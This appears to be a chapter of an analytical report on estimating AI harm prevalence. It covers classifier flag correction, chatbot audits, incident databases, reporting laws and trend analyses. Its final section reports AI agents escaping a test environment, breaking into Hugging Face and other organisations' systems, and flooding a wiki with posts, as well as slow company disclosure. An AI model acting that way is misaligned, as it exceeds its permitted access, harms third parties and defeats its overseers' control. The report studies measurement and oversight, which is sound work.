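Only 900 of the 5,895 flags, or 15%, are right. On a test set in which half the conversations are harmful, 99% of the same classifier's flags would be right, so a good result on such a test is little evidence of how often its flags are right in real use. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) plots how the share of correct flags depends on prevalence for three filters that detect crisis messages.

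The flag rate of 0.59% is almost six times the true prevalence, and it also tracks changes in prevalence poorly. If harmful conversations double to 2,000, flags rise by only 15%, to 6,790. A rise in the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.59% would produce almost the same increase with no extra harm.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

In 1978 the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for imperfect screening tests. Let $p$ be the true prevalence, $q$ the flag rate, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false-positive rate. Flags come from both harmful and harmless conversations, so $q = sp + f(1-p)$. Solving for $p$ gives

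$$\hat p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

In the example this is (0.5895% – 0.5%) / (90% – 0.5%), which recovers the true 0.1%. But the analyst has to know $f$ very precisely, because the two numbers in the numerator are nearly equal.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed false-positive rate | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.45% | 0.16% |
| 90% | 0.50% | 0.10% |
| 90% | 0.55% | 0.04% |
| 90% | 0.60% | Below zero |
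| 80% | 0.50% | 0.11% |

An error of 0.05 percentage points in the false-positive rate cuts the estimate by more than half, while an error of ten points in the sensitivity barely changes it. People would have to check about 76,000 harmless conversations to measure a false-positive rate of 0.5% to within 0.05 points with 95% confidence.

They would also have to repeat the work, because the false-positive rate changes with what people talk about. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations about personal advice and 0.3% of all others. If advice makes up 28% of use, the overall rate is 0.50%. If advice grows to 35%, the rate is 0.55%, and an analyst who still subtracts 0.50% will wrongly conclude that prevalence has risen by half. A seven-point shift is plausible, since in Rijo's figures the share of writing requests fell by 13 points in just over two years. Engineers also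 adjust the classifier's thresholds, which changes both error rates. OpenAI, for example, has admitted that its content filter sometimes underestimates severity and said that it was tuning the thresholds.

The same formula shows how much the missing error rates matter for OpenAI's estimate. If 0.15% were the raw share of users flagged, a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% would put the true share at 0.06%, or about 450,000 of 800 million people. A sensitivity of 50% and no false positives would put it at 0.3%, or 2.4 million people.

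Even a classifier that reads messages one at a time and wrongly flags only one in 100,000 will wrongly flag about 0.1% of users who send 100 messages in a week. That share grows as people send more messages, even if their distress and the classifier stay the same.

Outsiders can test a classifier's sensitivity by staging harmful conversations and checking whether it flags them. For Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's account, and the parents' accounts received no alerts. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese article that relays Reuters, reports OpenAI's reply that linking can take hours to take effect, so most tests may have ended before the alerts were active. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough.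 Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered alerts.

The result is worrying for parents but gives only a weak estimate of the classifier's sensitivity. OpenAI says that both software and human reviewers help detect the cases that lead to an alert, so a missing alert could mean that the software failed to flag the case or that a reviewer decided not to send one.

### Correcting many machine labels with a few human ones

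*Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids the need to know the two error rates in advance. The classifier labels all $N$ conversations. People then label a random audit of $n$ of them, and the analyst subtracts the classifier's average error in the audit from its overall flag rate:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(m_j - y_j)$$

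$m$ is the machine label and $y$ the human label, each 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. In the example, an audit of 10,000 conversations would typically contain 59 flagged conversations and 10 harmful ones, so the classifier overcounts by 49 in 10,000, or 0.49 percentage points. Subtracting this from the flagged rate of 0.59% gives 0.10%. Because the audit comes from the same week as the flags, the correction still holds if the false-positive rate changes.

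This removes the bias on average, but the estimate can still be imprecise. The next table gives the typical error of four ways to use 10,000 human labels when 1,000 in a million conversations are actually harmful.

| Method | Typical error (conversations per million) |
|---|---|
| Random audit, human labels only | 316 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 712 |
| The same, with the best weight on the machine labels | 294 |
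| Audit of 1,000 flagged and 9,000 unflagged conversations | 125 |

With this classifier, the basic method does worse than ignoring the machine labels, because false alarms vary randomly between audits and add more noise than the flags remove. A later version multiplies the machine labels by a weight between zero and one, but here the best weight is about 0.15 and the gain is small. If the false-positive rate were 0.01% instead of 0.5%, the basic method's typical error would fall to about 141.

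The best option in the table gives each flagged conversation a 17% chance of being selected for human review and each unflagged one a 0.9% chance. The analyst estimates the number of harmful conversations in each group and adds the two estimates. A simple random audit would need about 64,000 labels to be as precise. The unflagged group has to be included because it is the only source of information about what the classifier misses.

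### An audit of 600 conversations

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) ran a similar audit of Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Four of the six researchers work for the company. The team drew 20,000 sessions at random and had a language model judge each one four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians then read only the sessions that the language model had flagged and Ash's separate safety classifier had missed.

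| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Judgements needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Flagged sessions | 576 | 224 |
| Caught by the safety classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Read by clinicians | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed by clinicians | 45 (16%) | 35 (51%) |
| Confirmed, with no crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

The stricter threshold in December tripled the share of reviewed flags that were correct. It could also have missed more cases, but Ash had not failed in any of the 318 September sessions that only the looser threshold flagged.

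Clinicians also read 600 sessions drawn at random from the 20,000, without knowing the judge's verdicts, because reading only flagged sessions wouldn't show what the judge had missed. They found six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. At the stricter threshold, the judge had flagged all six and five others, which gives an estimated false-positive rate of 0.84%. Its estimated sensitivity is 100%, but with only six cases the 95% interval runs from 54% to 100%.

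At the stricter threshold, the judge flagged 482 of the 20,000 sessions, or 2.4%. The Rogan–Gladen formula and prediction-powered inference both correct this to about 1.6%, while the 600 human labels alone give 1.0%. That gap could easily be due to chance. Adding the 20,000 machine labels to the 600 human ones reduces the typical error only from 0.41 to 0.37 percentage points, because the judge's false-positive rate is estimated from the same 600 sessions.

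The audit is even less informative about the much rarer event that matters most, a session in which Ash failed to offer crisis resources. Stamatis and colleagues found three such sessions among those flagged and estimated that there were at most about 5.5 in all, after allowing for the judge's uncertain sensitivity. The random audit found none in 600, which rules out a failure rate above 0.5%, or 100 sessions in 20,000. The estimate of 5.5 assumes that the judge detects Ash's failures as often as it detects other cases. It may detect them less often, since unusual language could confuse both the judge and Ash. One user wrote about self-harm in a private code of shapes and colours, and Ash's safety classifier did not react to the code alone.

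### What an audit costs

An audit of this kind is still far cheaper than a health survey. At five minutes per conversation, one person working full-time could read 10,000 in about five months, or 830 hours. England's infection survey cost nearly £1 billion, and fewer than one in five people invited to its sister survey returned a usable swab. An AI provider doesn't have to post tests or persuade people to take part. It can also draw a new sample every week, and a sample of 10,000 labelled conversations gives nearly the same precision whether it is drawn from a million conversations or a billion.

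Reading every flagged conversation may be impossible. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. Finding people who need help requires reading as many flagged conversations as possible, but a sample is enough to estimate how many such conversations exist.

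The loss of privacy is a more serious drawback of human review than the labour it requires. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports from leaked documents that people already read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that these prompts can include sensitive personal information. Human review is therefore feasible, but many users would probably object to it. If a provider lets users opt out, those who discuss suicide may be especially likely to do so, which is a milder version of the refusal problem in health surveys.

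### Labels, outcomes and other providers

An audit relies on a person to judge whether a conversation was harmful, while a random swab survey relies on a laboratory test to detect the virus. OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another on 71 to 77% of the responses they rated as desirable or undesirable. If their mistakes were independent and equally common in both directions, each clinician would depart from a shared standard about 15% of the time. Stamatis and colleagues' reviewers agreed in 97% of cases, but they had the easier task of judging whether a session contained any suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

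Reviewers' errors matter most when harm is rare. If reviewers wrongly label one in 1,000 harmless conversations as harmful, a true prevalence of 0.1% will appear as about 0.2%, and prediction-powered inference will reproduce the error because it treats human labels as correct. Having a second reviewer check every positive label would remove most of this error with little extra work, because there are few positive labels.

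One provider's users are also not the whole population. Ash's users come to it for mental health support, so its figure of 1% of sessions can't be applied to ChatGPT. Combining estimates from several providers would require knowing how many conversations each one hosts, and Mengesha and colleagues note that such data are missing or private for most kinds of AI harm. Even perfect audits at OpenAI and Anthropic would miss people who use an open-weight model at home.

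Finally, a transcript does not reliably show what happened to the user. One of the three sessions that Stamatis and colleagues counted as failures ended without crisis resources, yet the user wrote afterwards that the urge to self-harm had gone away. Another user might receive every recommended phone number and still come to harm after closing the app, which the log would not show. Companies learn of such outcomes in other ways, often much later. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a California court had combined mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file more.

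## AI incident counts and what they miss

People outside the AI companies learn about harm from AI mostly through incidents that someone chose or was required to report. Public databases collect these incidents from the news, and a few laws require companies to report them to a government. A rising count is hard to interpret because AI systems may have become more dangerous, more people may be using them, or a larger share of the harm may be getting reported.

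### How an incident enters a database

The best-known public collections include the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Both draw mainly on news articles, but they count differently, as Mengesha and colleagues explain.

Volunteers submit reports to the AI Incident Database (AIID). By spring 2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors, most of whom send in articles they happen to have read. Editors then decide whether an article describes an incident, a term that covers alleged harms and near misses. The OECD monitor is automated. A news platform supplies clusters of related articles, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could have led to harm) and unrelated news. The software groups articles only within a moving window of four days, so a follow-up article a week later can become a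 second incident. This probably helps explain why the OECD monitor listed 9,218 incidents when the AIID listed 1,460.

Duplicates can distort a trend as well as a total. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The number of matching entries rose almost tenfold, from 8 for 2024 to 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

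An incident reaches either database only if someone notices the harm, recognises that AI played a part, keeps a record and passes it to someone who reports it. The database must then pick up the report and accept it as within scope. If each of these six steps succeeds 60% of the time, 47 of every 1,000 incidents will appear. If press interest raises one step's success rate to 90%, the count will rise to 70, although no more harm has occurred.

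Some harms are much more likely than others to pass these steps. A chatbot's shocking reply to an American user may go viral within hours. A credit-scoring model that penalises applicants from certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may harm thousands of people without any of them learning why the bank refused them.

### Incidents that companies must report

Legal duties to report should make a count less dependent on journalists. The table summarises the main ones.

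| Rule | Who must report, and what | Deadline | Access to the reports | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California vehicle rules | Companies testing autonomous vehicles: every collision, and yearly miles driven | 10 days for collisions | Public | In force for the 2019–2025 data discussed below |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems: serious incidents | 15 days, less for the gravest | National authorities | Adopted in 2024 |
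| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk: serious incidents | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office | Adopted in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers: catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches, loss of control | 15 days | State government | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers: critical safety incidents | 72 hours | State financial regulator | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

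The dates for the two state laws come from Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Based on those dates, the duty to report under New York's law has not begun as of December 2026.

Few of these reports will reach the public. Mengesha and colleagues reviewed the law as of May 2026 and found that EU reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. They also argue that the EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. New York will publish too infrequently for an analyst who wants weekly counts. Incident reports there are exempt from the state's public-records law, and the regulator will publish only anonymised summaries, once a year from 2028, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence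 Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

New York's 72 hours also start only when the company determines that an incident occurred, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, which describes the version signed in December 2025. A company that takes two months to reach that conclusion can still meet the deadline. The stream of incident reports may also change soon. The New York office can accept federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reports, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* notes, and in March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws.

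California's vehicle rules are the exception because they require companies to report minor events as well as disasters, and to disclose how far their vehicles drove. These data offer a rare chance to test what a news-based count misses.

### Three factors in one count

Leaving delays aside, the number of reported incidents is a product of three factors:

$$C = h \times E \times \pi$$

Here $h$ is the rate of harm per use, $E$ is exposure, and $\pi$ is the share of harms that enter the data. In each case in the table, reports triple from 10 to 30, but for different reasons.

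| | Harms per million uses | Uses | Share reported | Reports | Reports per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 1 million | 1% | 10 | 10 |
| More dangerous system | 3,000 | 1 million | 1% | 30 | 30 |
| More use | 1,000 | 3 million | 1% | 30 | 10 |
| More press attention | 1,000 | 1 million | 3% | 30 | 30 |
| Safer system, more use, more attention | 500 | 4 million | 1.5% | 30 | 7.5 |

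The last column divides reports by exposure, which identifies the case in which only use has grown. This ratio, $C/E$, equals $h\pi$, so it cannot distinguish a more dangerous system from more press attention. In the last row, total harm has doubled even though each use has become half as dangerous.

Exposure adjustment works best when companies must report harm. Since 2021, American regulators have required companies to report certain crashes of self-driving vehicles. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 such crashes over an estimated 57 million miles in 2024, and 1,021 over an estimated 187 million miles in 2025. Crashes almost doubled, but crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.5.

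The mileage for 2025 is the less reliable of the two figures in this calculation. The researchers started from milestones announced by Waymo, the largest operator, and scaled them up using Waymo's share of the industry. They averaged two estimates of that share, 49% based on miles driven and 68% based on crash reports. The second estimate assumes that Waymo's vehicles crash as often per mile as everyone else's. The crash rate for 2025 would be about 4.4 with a share of 49% and about 7.5 with a share of 68%. Both are below 9.4, so the conclusion that the rate fell holds with either estimate.

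### Vehicle incidents in the news and in official records

Abraham and colleagues wanted to know whether news reports alone would reveal such changes. For January 2019 to February 2025, they compared the autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AIID with the collisions that companies had to report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The AIID incidents range from none to four a month, and the DMV collisions reach 22 a month.

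They also used fixed rules to sort each month of each series into one of six phases, based on the current count and its recent trend. The phases run from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated", and each would call for a different regulatory response. They then used an algorithm to search both series for changepoints, which are months when the typical level shifted abruptly.

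| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation in the same month | 0.123 |
| Highest correlation with one series shifted by up to six months | 0.199, at two months |
| Months in which both series were in the same phase | 15.3% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 9.7% |
| Official changepoints that also appear in the news series | 2 of 5 |

Cohen's κ measures agreement between the two series beyond chance, as a share of the most that is possible. Here it is (15.3 – 9.7) / (100 – 9.7) = 0.062, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The percentages are slightly uncertain because Abraham and colleagues say the comparison covers 85 months, but the dates they give span only 74.

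News-based incident counts can be badly misleading, as they were for Cruise. The company suspended its robotaxis in October 2023 after one of them struck and dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the official records fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the AIID, average incidents rose slightly over the following six months, as coverage of the accident spiked. The rise is not statistically significant, but an official with only the news series would have seen no sign that the vehicles were out of service.

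Bias does not fully explain the low figures. The AIID has no incidents in 54% of months, whereas the official series has at least one collision every month and so is never in the first phase. The two series could therefore agree in at most 46% of months. In those months they agreed a third of the time, against about a fifth expected by chance, which is weak agreement but better than κ suggests.

Small numbers also lower the correlation. The official records contain 793 collisions, or about 11 a month. If the monthly count had a standard deviation of 5 and journalists covered a random 7.5% of collisions, this unbiased news series would still have a correlation of only about 0.4 with the official one. It would average fewer than one article a month, so most of its variation would be due to chance. The observed correlation of 0.123 is well below 0.4, so small numbers alone don't explain it.

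The two series differ partly because they count different events. The official one covers collisions in California, while the AIID includes other states and other kinds of failure. Two of the three vehicle incidents rated most serious in the database concern the navigation app Waze during a wildfire and allegations that Tesla misrepresented its software. Neither belongs in a count of collisions by self-driving cars. A fairer test would have first restricted the AIID to collisions in California.

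Even the direction of the news series depends on how incidents are counted. Abraham and colleagues counted them by event date and found a significant rise in a regression over the whole period from 2014. An earlier analysis by report date showed a downward trend.

They also divided the AIID incidents by the miles driven in California from December 2020 to November 2024. The raw count was flat and the rate per million miles fell. They conclude that the number of incidents is explained by growing deployment rather than growing danger. That may be true, but the fall in the rate could easily be due to chance (p = 0.274), and the incidents come from several states while the miles come from one. The federal crash reports are much better evidence that driving became safer per mile.

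### What expert readers add

Abraham and colleagues address this by having experts interpret the reports. They write in a workshop abstract that expert reading "recovers regime boundaries the statistics miss".

To show this, they read the AIID's vehicle incidents without using the official data. They excluded Tesla, whose cars had human supervision, and focused on California. They assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so any large change in incidents must come from a change in miles driven. They identified three turning points from the articles: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's expansion in June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal in October 2023.

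The first date lies before the official series begins. The other two are close to official changepoints, but neither matches one exactly.

| Official changepoint | Algorithm on the news series | Expert reading |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | – | – |
| February 2021 | February 2021 | – |
| December 2021 | – | June 2022 |
| August 2023 | – | October 2023 |
| November 2024 | November 2024 | – |

The algorithm also produced a false alarm in October 2022. The experts appeared to do about as well, and they found changes that the algorithm had missed, but a match to within six months is easy to achieve. About three-quarters of all months in the comparison are within six months of an official changepoint, so two dates picked at random would both match more than half the time.

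The readers also knew the history of the industry. Anyone who follows self-driving cars can recall without a database that Cruise stopped in October 2023. A proper test would give the articles to several experts who know the field but not the official counts, ask each for dates, and fix in advance how close a date must be to count as correct. Ideally, it would use an industry whose history the experts had not lived through.

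Assuming that cars do not become more dangerous is a more serious problem than hindsight, because every rise in incidents is then attributed to more driving, even if a software update made the cars worse. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their reading identifies changes in deployment, not in underlying risk. Their reading is useful for estimating $E$, since the articles contain information about who was driving where that a bare count discards. But a regulator mostly wants to know about $h$, which the method treats as known.

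### Deepfakes and GitHub stars

Abraham and colleagues' second case, deepfakes, has no equivalent of miles driven because no one records how many deepfakes people make. As a substitute, they used stars on GitHub, a code-sharing website where users star projects to bookmark them. They added up the stars of eight popular deepfake tools and halved each star's value every 24 months to account for tools going out of date.

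They then modelled the expected number of incidents $\mu_t$ in month $t$ as

$$\log \mu_t = a + b_1 t + b_2 t^2 + c\,M_t + \log E_t$$

where $M_t$ is the volume of Google searches for "deepfake", as a measure of public attention, and $E_t$ is the index of stars. A month's excess risk is the logarithm of actual incidents divided by expected ones. Among 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, they found a lasting upward shift in excess risk in March 2022, a year before the raw counts surged. They call deepfakes "endemic and unmitigated" since then.

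They attribute the March 2022 shift to the release of powerful face-swapping tools and name two, Roop and FaceFusion. But according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, Roop's GitHub page dates from 28 May 2023 and FaceFusion's from 17 August 2023, 14 and 17 months after the shift. The tools fit the surge in raw counts during 2023 much better, though that surge also began months before either tool appeared.

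The date of the main shift is also unstable. With a half-life of six or twelve months for the stars, it moves to February 2022. In a repeat analysis with the original 24-month half-life, it moves to September 2021. If the algorithm can divide the period into five segments instead of three, excess risk first rises clearly above average in January 2023. In all these versions, recent years differ from the early ones, but that was already clear from the rise in incidents from almost none to 13 a month.

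The equation's two time terms, $b_1 t$ and $b_2 t^2$, fit a smooth curve to the growth in incidents. Excess risk is what remains after the model removes that curve, so a positive value means that incidents were above the model's trend line, not that deepfakes had become more harmful per use. If harm per use rose steadily for years, the curve would absorb most of the rise, and excess risk would hardly change.

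Stars are also a poor measure of use. A programmer may star a tool and never run it, and someone who makes a fake with a commercial phone app may never visit GitHub. News coverage of deepfakes probably also brings the tools more stars, so dividing by stars removes some of the effect of media attention along with that of exposure. Fixing the coefficient of $\log E_t$ at one also assumes that twice as many stars mean twice as many incidents.

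In the most recent period, February to September 2025, there were 13.2 incidents a month, the highest rate in the series. But stars had risen even faster, so excess risk was close to its historical average, and under the five-segment version the rules classify the period as "rare and mitigated". Abraham and colleagues say it is an open question whether the risk really declined or stars simply grew faster than incidents. The main 43-month segment is also hard to interpret, because it is "unmitigated" in the simple classification and "mitigated" in the one they used for vehicles.

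With so few early incidents, estimates of which policies worked are also fragile. The researchers report that deepfake risk fell significantly after TikTok tightened its rules in August 2020, and they contrast this success with the apparent failure of later laws. They compared the three months before the change with the three months after. The database was gaining only 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month at the time, so each period contains about one incident.

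### Four trajectories

Mengesha and colleagues ask for less than a phase. They compare two periods and try only to establish whether exposure and harm per use each went up or down. An analyst first uses their template to write a precise monitoring question, and then estimates harm and exposure from the best evidence available:

- **Tier 1:** an authoritative source counts the quantity directly.
- **Tier 2:** the analyst combines several partial sources.
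- **Tier 3:** experts give a plausible range.
- **Tier 4:** the analyst abstains, because the experts disagree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

The weakest estimate determines how much confidence the result deserves. The two directions then give one of four trajectories.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |

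"Concentrating" means that fewer people face the risk but those who do fare worse, which calls for targeted protection. Total harm can still grow when the trajectory is "mitigating." In the estimates for chatbots and self-harm, the trajectory is mitigating because harm per conversation fell to 0.56 of its 2024 level, but harmful responses rose by 1.6 million.

The researchers assumed that each estimate of harm could be off by a factor of 2 in either direction, and each estimate of exposure by a factor of 1.5. They then drew many random values within those margins. About 82% of draws are classified as mitigating and 14% as escalating, and in the remaining 4% the change is too small to classify. An adjustment then moves more weight to "unclassifiable" when draws disagree about direction. The published result is 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating.

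The 58.6% is therefore not the probability that chatbots became safer. It also depends on factors of 2 and 1.5, which the researchers say they chose by judgement. The simulation draws harm and exposure independently, although the harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by a failure rate. If the true number of conversations was twice the estimate, the number of harmful responses was too, and harm per conversation would not change. So the result depends entirely on whether the failure rate really fell from 60% to 33%.

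### Failure rates from deliberately difficult conversations

Those failure rates come from test conversations that OpenAI says "are adversarially selected for high likelihood of eliciting undesired responses", so the rates do not represent ordinary use. Mengesha and colleagues nonetheless applied them to every conversation in which a user sought support for suicidal thoughts.

The next table shows how much this could matter. The first row is the published estimate. The other two assume that only a tenth of real conversations are as difficult as the tests, and that in 2024 ChatGPT failed in 5% of the rest. Both figures are invented, since no one has published the real ones.

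| Assumption | Harmful responses, 2024 | Harmful responses, 2025 | Harm per conversation, 2025 relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations are as difficult as the tests | 2.4 million | 4 million | 0.56 |
| A tenth are; failures in the rest stay at 5% | 0.42 million | 0.94 million | 0.75 |
| A tenth are; failures in the rest rise to 9% | 0.42 million | 1.37 million | 1.09 |

The totals could easily be several times too high. The direction of the trend is more certain, but not guaranteed. If ordinary conversations got somewhat worse while difficult ones got much better, the trend would be upward. That seems unlikely, because OpenAI also estimates that its new safeguards reduced unsatisfactory responses about self-harm by 65%, apparently in real use. Because the 65% is a relative figure, it supports the direction of the trend but not the number of harmful responses.

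The size of the improvement is uncertain even for difficult conversations. The researchers' series implies that the failure rate fell from about 60% for the older GPT-4o to 8% for the GPT-5 version of October 2025, a reduction of 87%. Clinicians who compared the same two models on 630 difficult responses about suicide and self-harm found only 52% fewer undesired answers from the GPT-5 version. A 52% reduction from 60% would leave a failure rate of 29%.

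Using 29% in the calculation raises harm per conversation for 2025 from 33% to between 43% and 49%, depending on how well the version in between performed. That would mean 5.1 to 5.8 million harmful responses, more than twice the 2024 number. The trajectory would still be mitigating, but only part of the improvement would remain, ranging from less than half to two-thirds.

The way OpenAI chose its test cases may also exaggerate progress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the company built these tests around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. Suppose an old and a new model each fail in a random 10% of conversations. If testers keep only the conversations in which the old model failed, its failure rate will be 100% and the new model's about 10%, although neither is better. Real test sets are not that extreme, and clinicians also found an improvement,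 but the size of the measured improvement depends on the test. Between August and October 2025, the failure rate fell by 44 to 47% on the addendum's two self-harm tests and by 61% on another of OpenAI's tests.

### When a stable bias cancels

Mengesha and colleagues have a general answer to such doubts. They argue that stable biases cancel out when an analyst compares two periods, so a trend can be right even if both totals are wrong. The formula for reported incidents bears this out:

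$$\frac{C_2}{C_1} = \frac{h_2}{h_1} \times \frac{E_2}{E_1} \times \frac{\pi_2}{\pi_1}$$

If the share reported is the same in both periods, the last fraction is one, and the trend in reports equals the trend in harm. Likewise, a count that always misses 60% of infections still gives the right growth rate. This works only if the bias multiplies the count by a constant. False alarms add to the count instead, which is why the classifier's count in the earlier example rose only 15% when harmful conversations doubled.

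$\pi$ may not stay constant. In the AIID, Mengesha and colleagues' software found two entries on chatbots and self-harm for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Of the twelve, six concerned individual people, three described safety tests, and three were broader accounts, one of which reported OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The software also estimated the number of harms behind each entry, and its total rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from the entry about OpenAI's estimate and another about harmful chatbot personas, so OpenAI's decision to publish a number contributed to the large apparent rise in harm.

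The researchers did not use these counts as their main estimate, but they describe them as consistent with its direction. Their own procedure requires at least three matching entries in each period to draw a trend, so they should not have drawn one from these counts.

Fraud statistics better illustrate how much a moderate change in $\pi$ can affect a count. Americans filed about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud with the FBI in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025. Older surveys suggest that only about 4.8% of fraud victims complain to an official body or consumer organisation. Fraud rose by half if that share was the same in both years, but did not rise at all if the share went from 4.8% to 7.3%, perhaps because the news made more victims realise they had been defrauded. Nobody measured the share in either year. The FBI's 2025 report counted about 4,400 investment complaints that mentioned AI, but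 it was the first to include a section on AI, so there is no comparable figure for 2024.

Mengesha and colleagues declined to classify deepfake investment scams for this reason, and because no one knows how many people the scammers approached. They also abstained on AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial firms and on wrongful arrests after a mistaken face match. They assigned a trajectory to only two of their five worked cases, chatbots and autonomous vehicles. For vehicles, companies had to report crashes under much the same rules in both years, so the share reported probably changed little. If the crash rate had stayed constant, that share would have had to fall by a factor of about 1.7 to produce this apparent improvement. A drop that large is hard to imagine in a mandatory system unless the regulator changes the reporting threshold, but it is quite possible in a count that depends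 on news coverage.

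## How selection bias in AI signals differs from that in epidemics

England could correct its COVID-19 tests with a random survey because $\delta$, the log odds ratio that describes who takes a test, changed slowly. Anyone who wants to correct AI flags, complaints or news reports in the same way relies on an argument with four premises:

1. The signals track the hidden state, so they rise when harm rises.
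2. Their bias is stable or changes slowly.
3. A trustworthy measure of the same state arrives later.
4. Measuring changes neither the state nor the signal.

If all four premises hold, an analyst can calibrate the fast signals against the trustworthy measure and rely on them until the next calibration. None of the premises held perfectly for COVID-19, and each is less likely to hold for AI.

### How well the premises hold

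Complaints and flags rise with some kinds of AI harm, but if a bank's credit model starts rejecting creditworthy applicants who never learn why, nobody complains. Many infected people also feel well and never take a test, but test results still followed the English epidemic because one virus caused both the symptomless infections and the illnesses, in fairly steady proportions. AI harms have no such common cause. An analyst can't use complaints about chatbots to learn about credit models, and so has to show for each type of harm that the signal follows it.

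The bias in English testing also shifted, because the rules changed abruptly in early 2022. The correction only requires that $\delta$ change little between surveys. REACT ran 19 rounds in 23 months, about one every five weeks. A provider that audits a random sample of conversations every week could therefore tolerate a bias that changes about five times as fast.

Self-driving cars have mandatory collision reports, but most AI harms have no later count that is very reliable. Infections also lacked one until England created its own benchmark. An AI provider can create a benchmark for any harm that is visible in a transcript, but not for what users do after they close the app.

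When an AI company bans a scammer, he may open a new account and word his requests differently, which makes his next scam harder to detect. Testing also changed the COVID-19 epidemic, because people who tested positive stayed at home and some people avoided tests because a positive result would cost them wages. But swabbing more people did not make the virus itself harder to detect.

### Companies publish the data by which others judge them

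On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It was slower to disclose that its agents had written to outside websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged this on 5 September, a day after outside researchers published the evidence. The researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

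According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI explained that the Hugging Face break-in had security consequences for a third party, while the wiki posts looked like a research finding. It added that the field has no clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended. The Next Web points out that OpenAI has signed an EU code of practice with reporting deadlines of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen for other serious harm. But those reports go to authorities rather than the public, and the deadlines run from when a company becomes aware of an incident, so they never start if the company never searches its logs.

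The prospect of punishment gives companies another reason not to report incidents. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined nine safety-critical American industries and found that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because fines can deter voluntary reports. High reporting rates are still possible in some cases. They cite an estimate that American aviation reporting captures 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife, though airlines have little reason to hide these collisions.

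Governments have hidden outbreaks for similar reasons, so AI companies differ from health authorities only in degree. In April 2003, Chinese officials acknowledged 37 cases of SARS in Beijing. The military surgeon Jiang Yanyong had already told journalists that hospitals were treating many more, and on 20 April the government raised the count to 339.

The difference is still large, because an epidemic is hard to hide from outsiders. In January 2020 Wuhan's official count was 41 cases, but three travellers from the city had tested positive in Thailand and Japan. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that about 3,300 people a day flew abroad from an airport serving 19 million, and that each infection was detectable for about ten days. On those figures, about one case in 575 should turn up abroad, so three cases abroad implied about 1,700 in Wuhan.

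AI incidents can leave traces outside the company too. ComplexDiscovery reports that Hugging Face's security team detected the intrusion before OpenAI announced it. But no one knows what share of incidents leaves a visible trace, so there is no equivalent of the one-in-575 figure. Even the victims may not notice an incident. When Anthropic contacted two organisations whose systems its models had entered, neither had detected anything.

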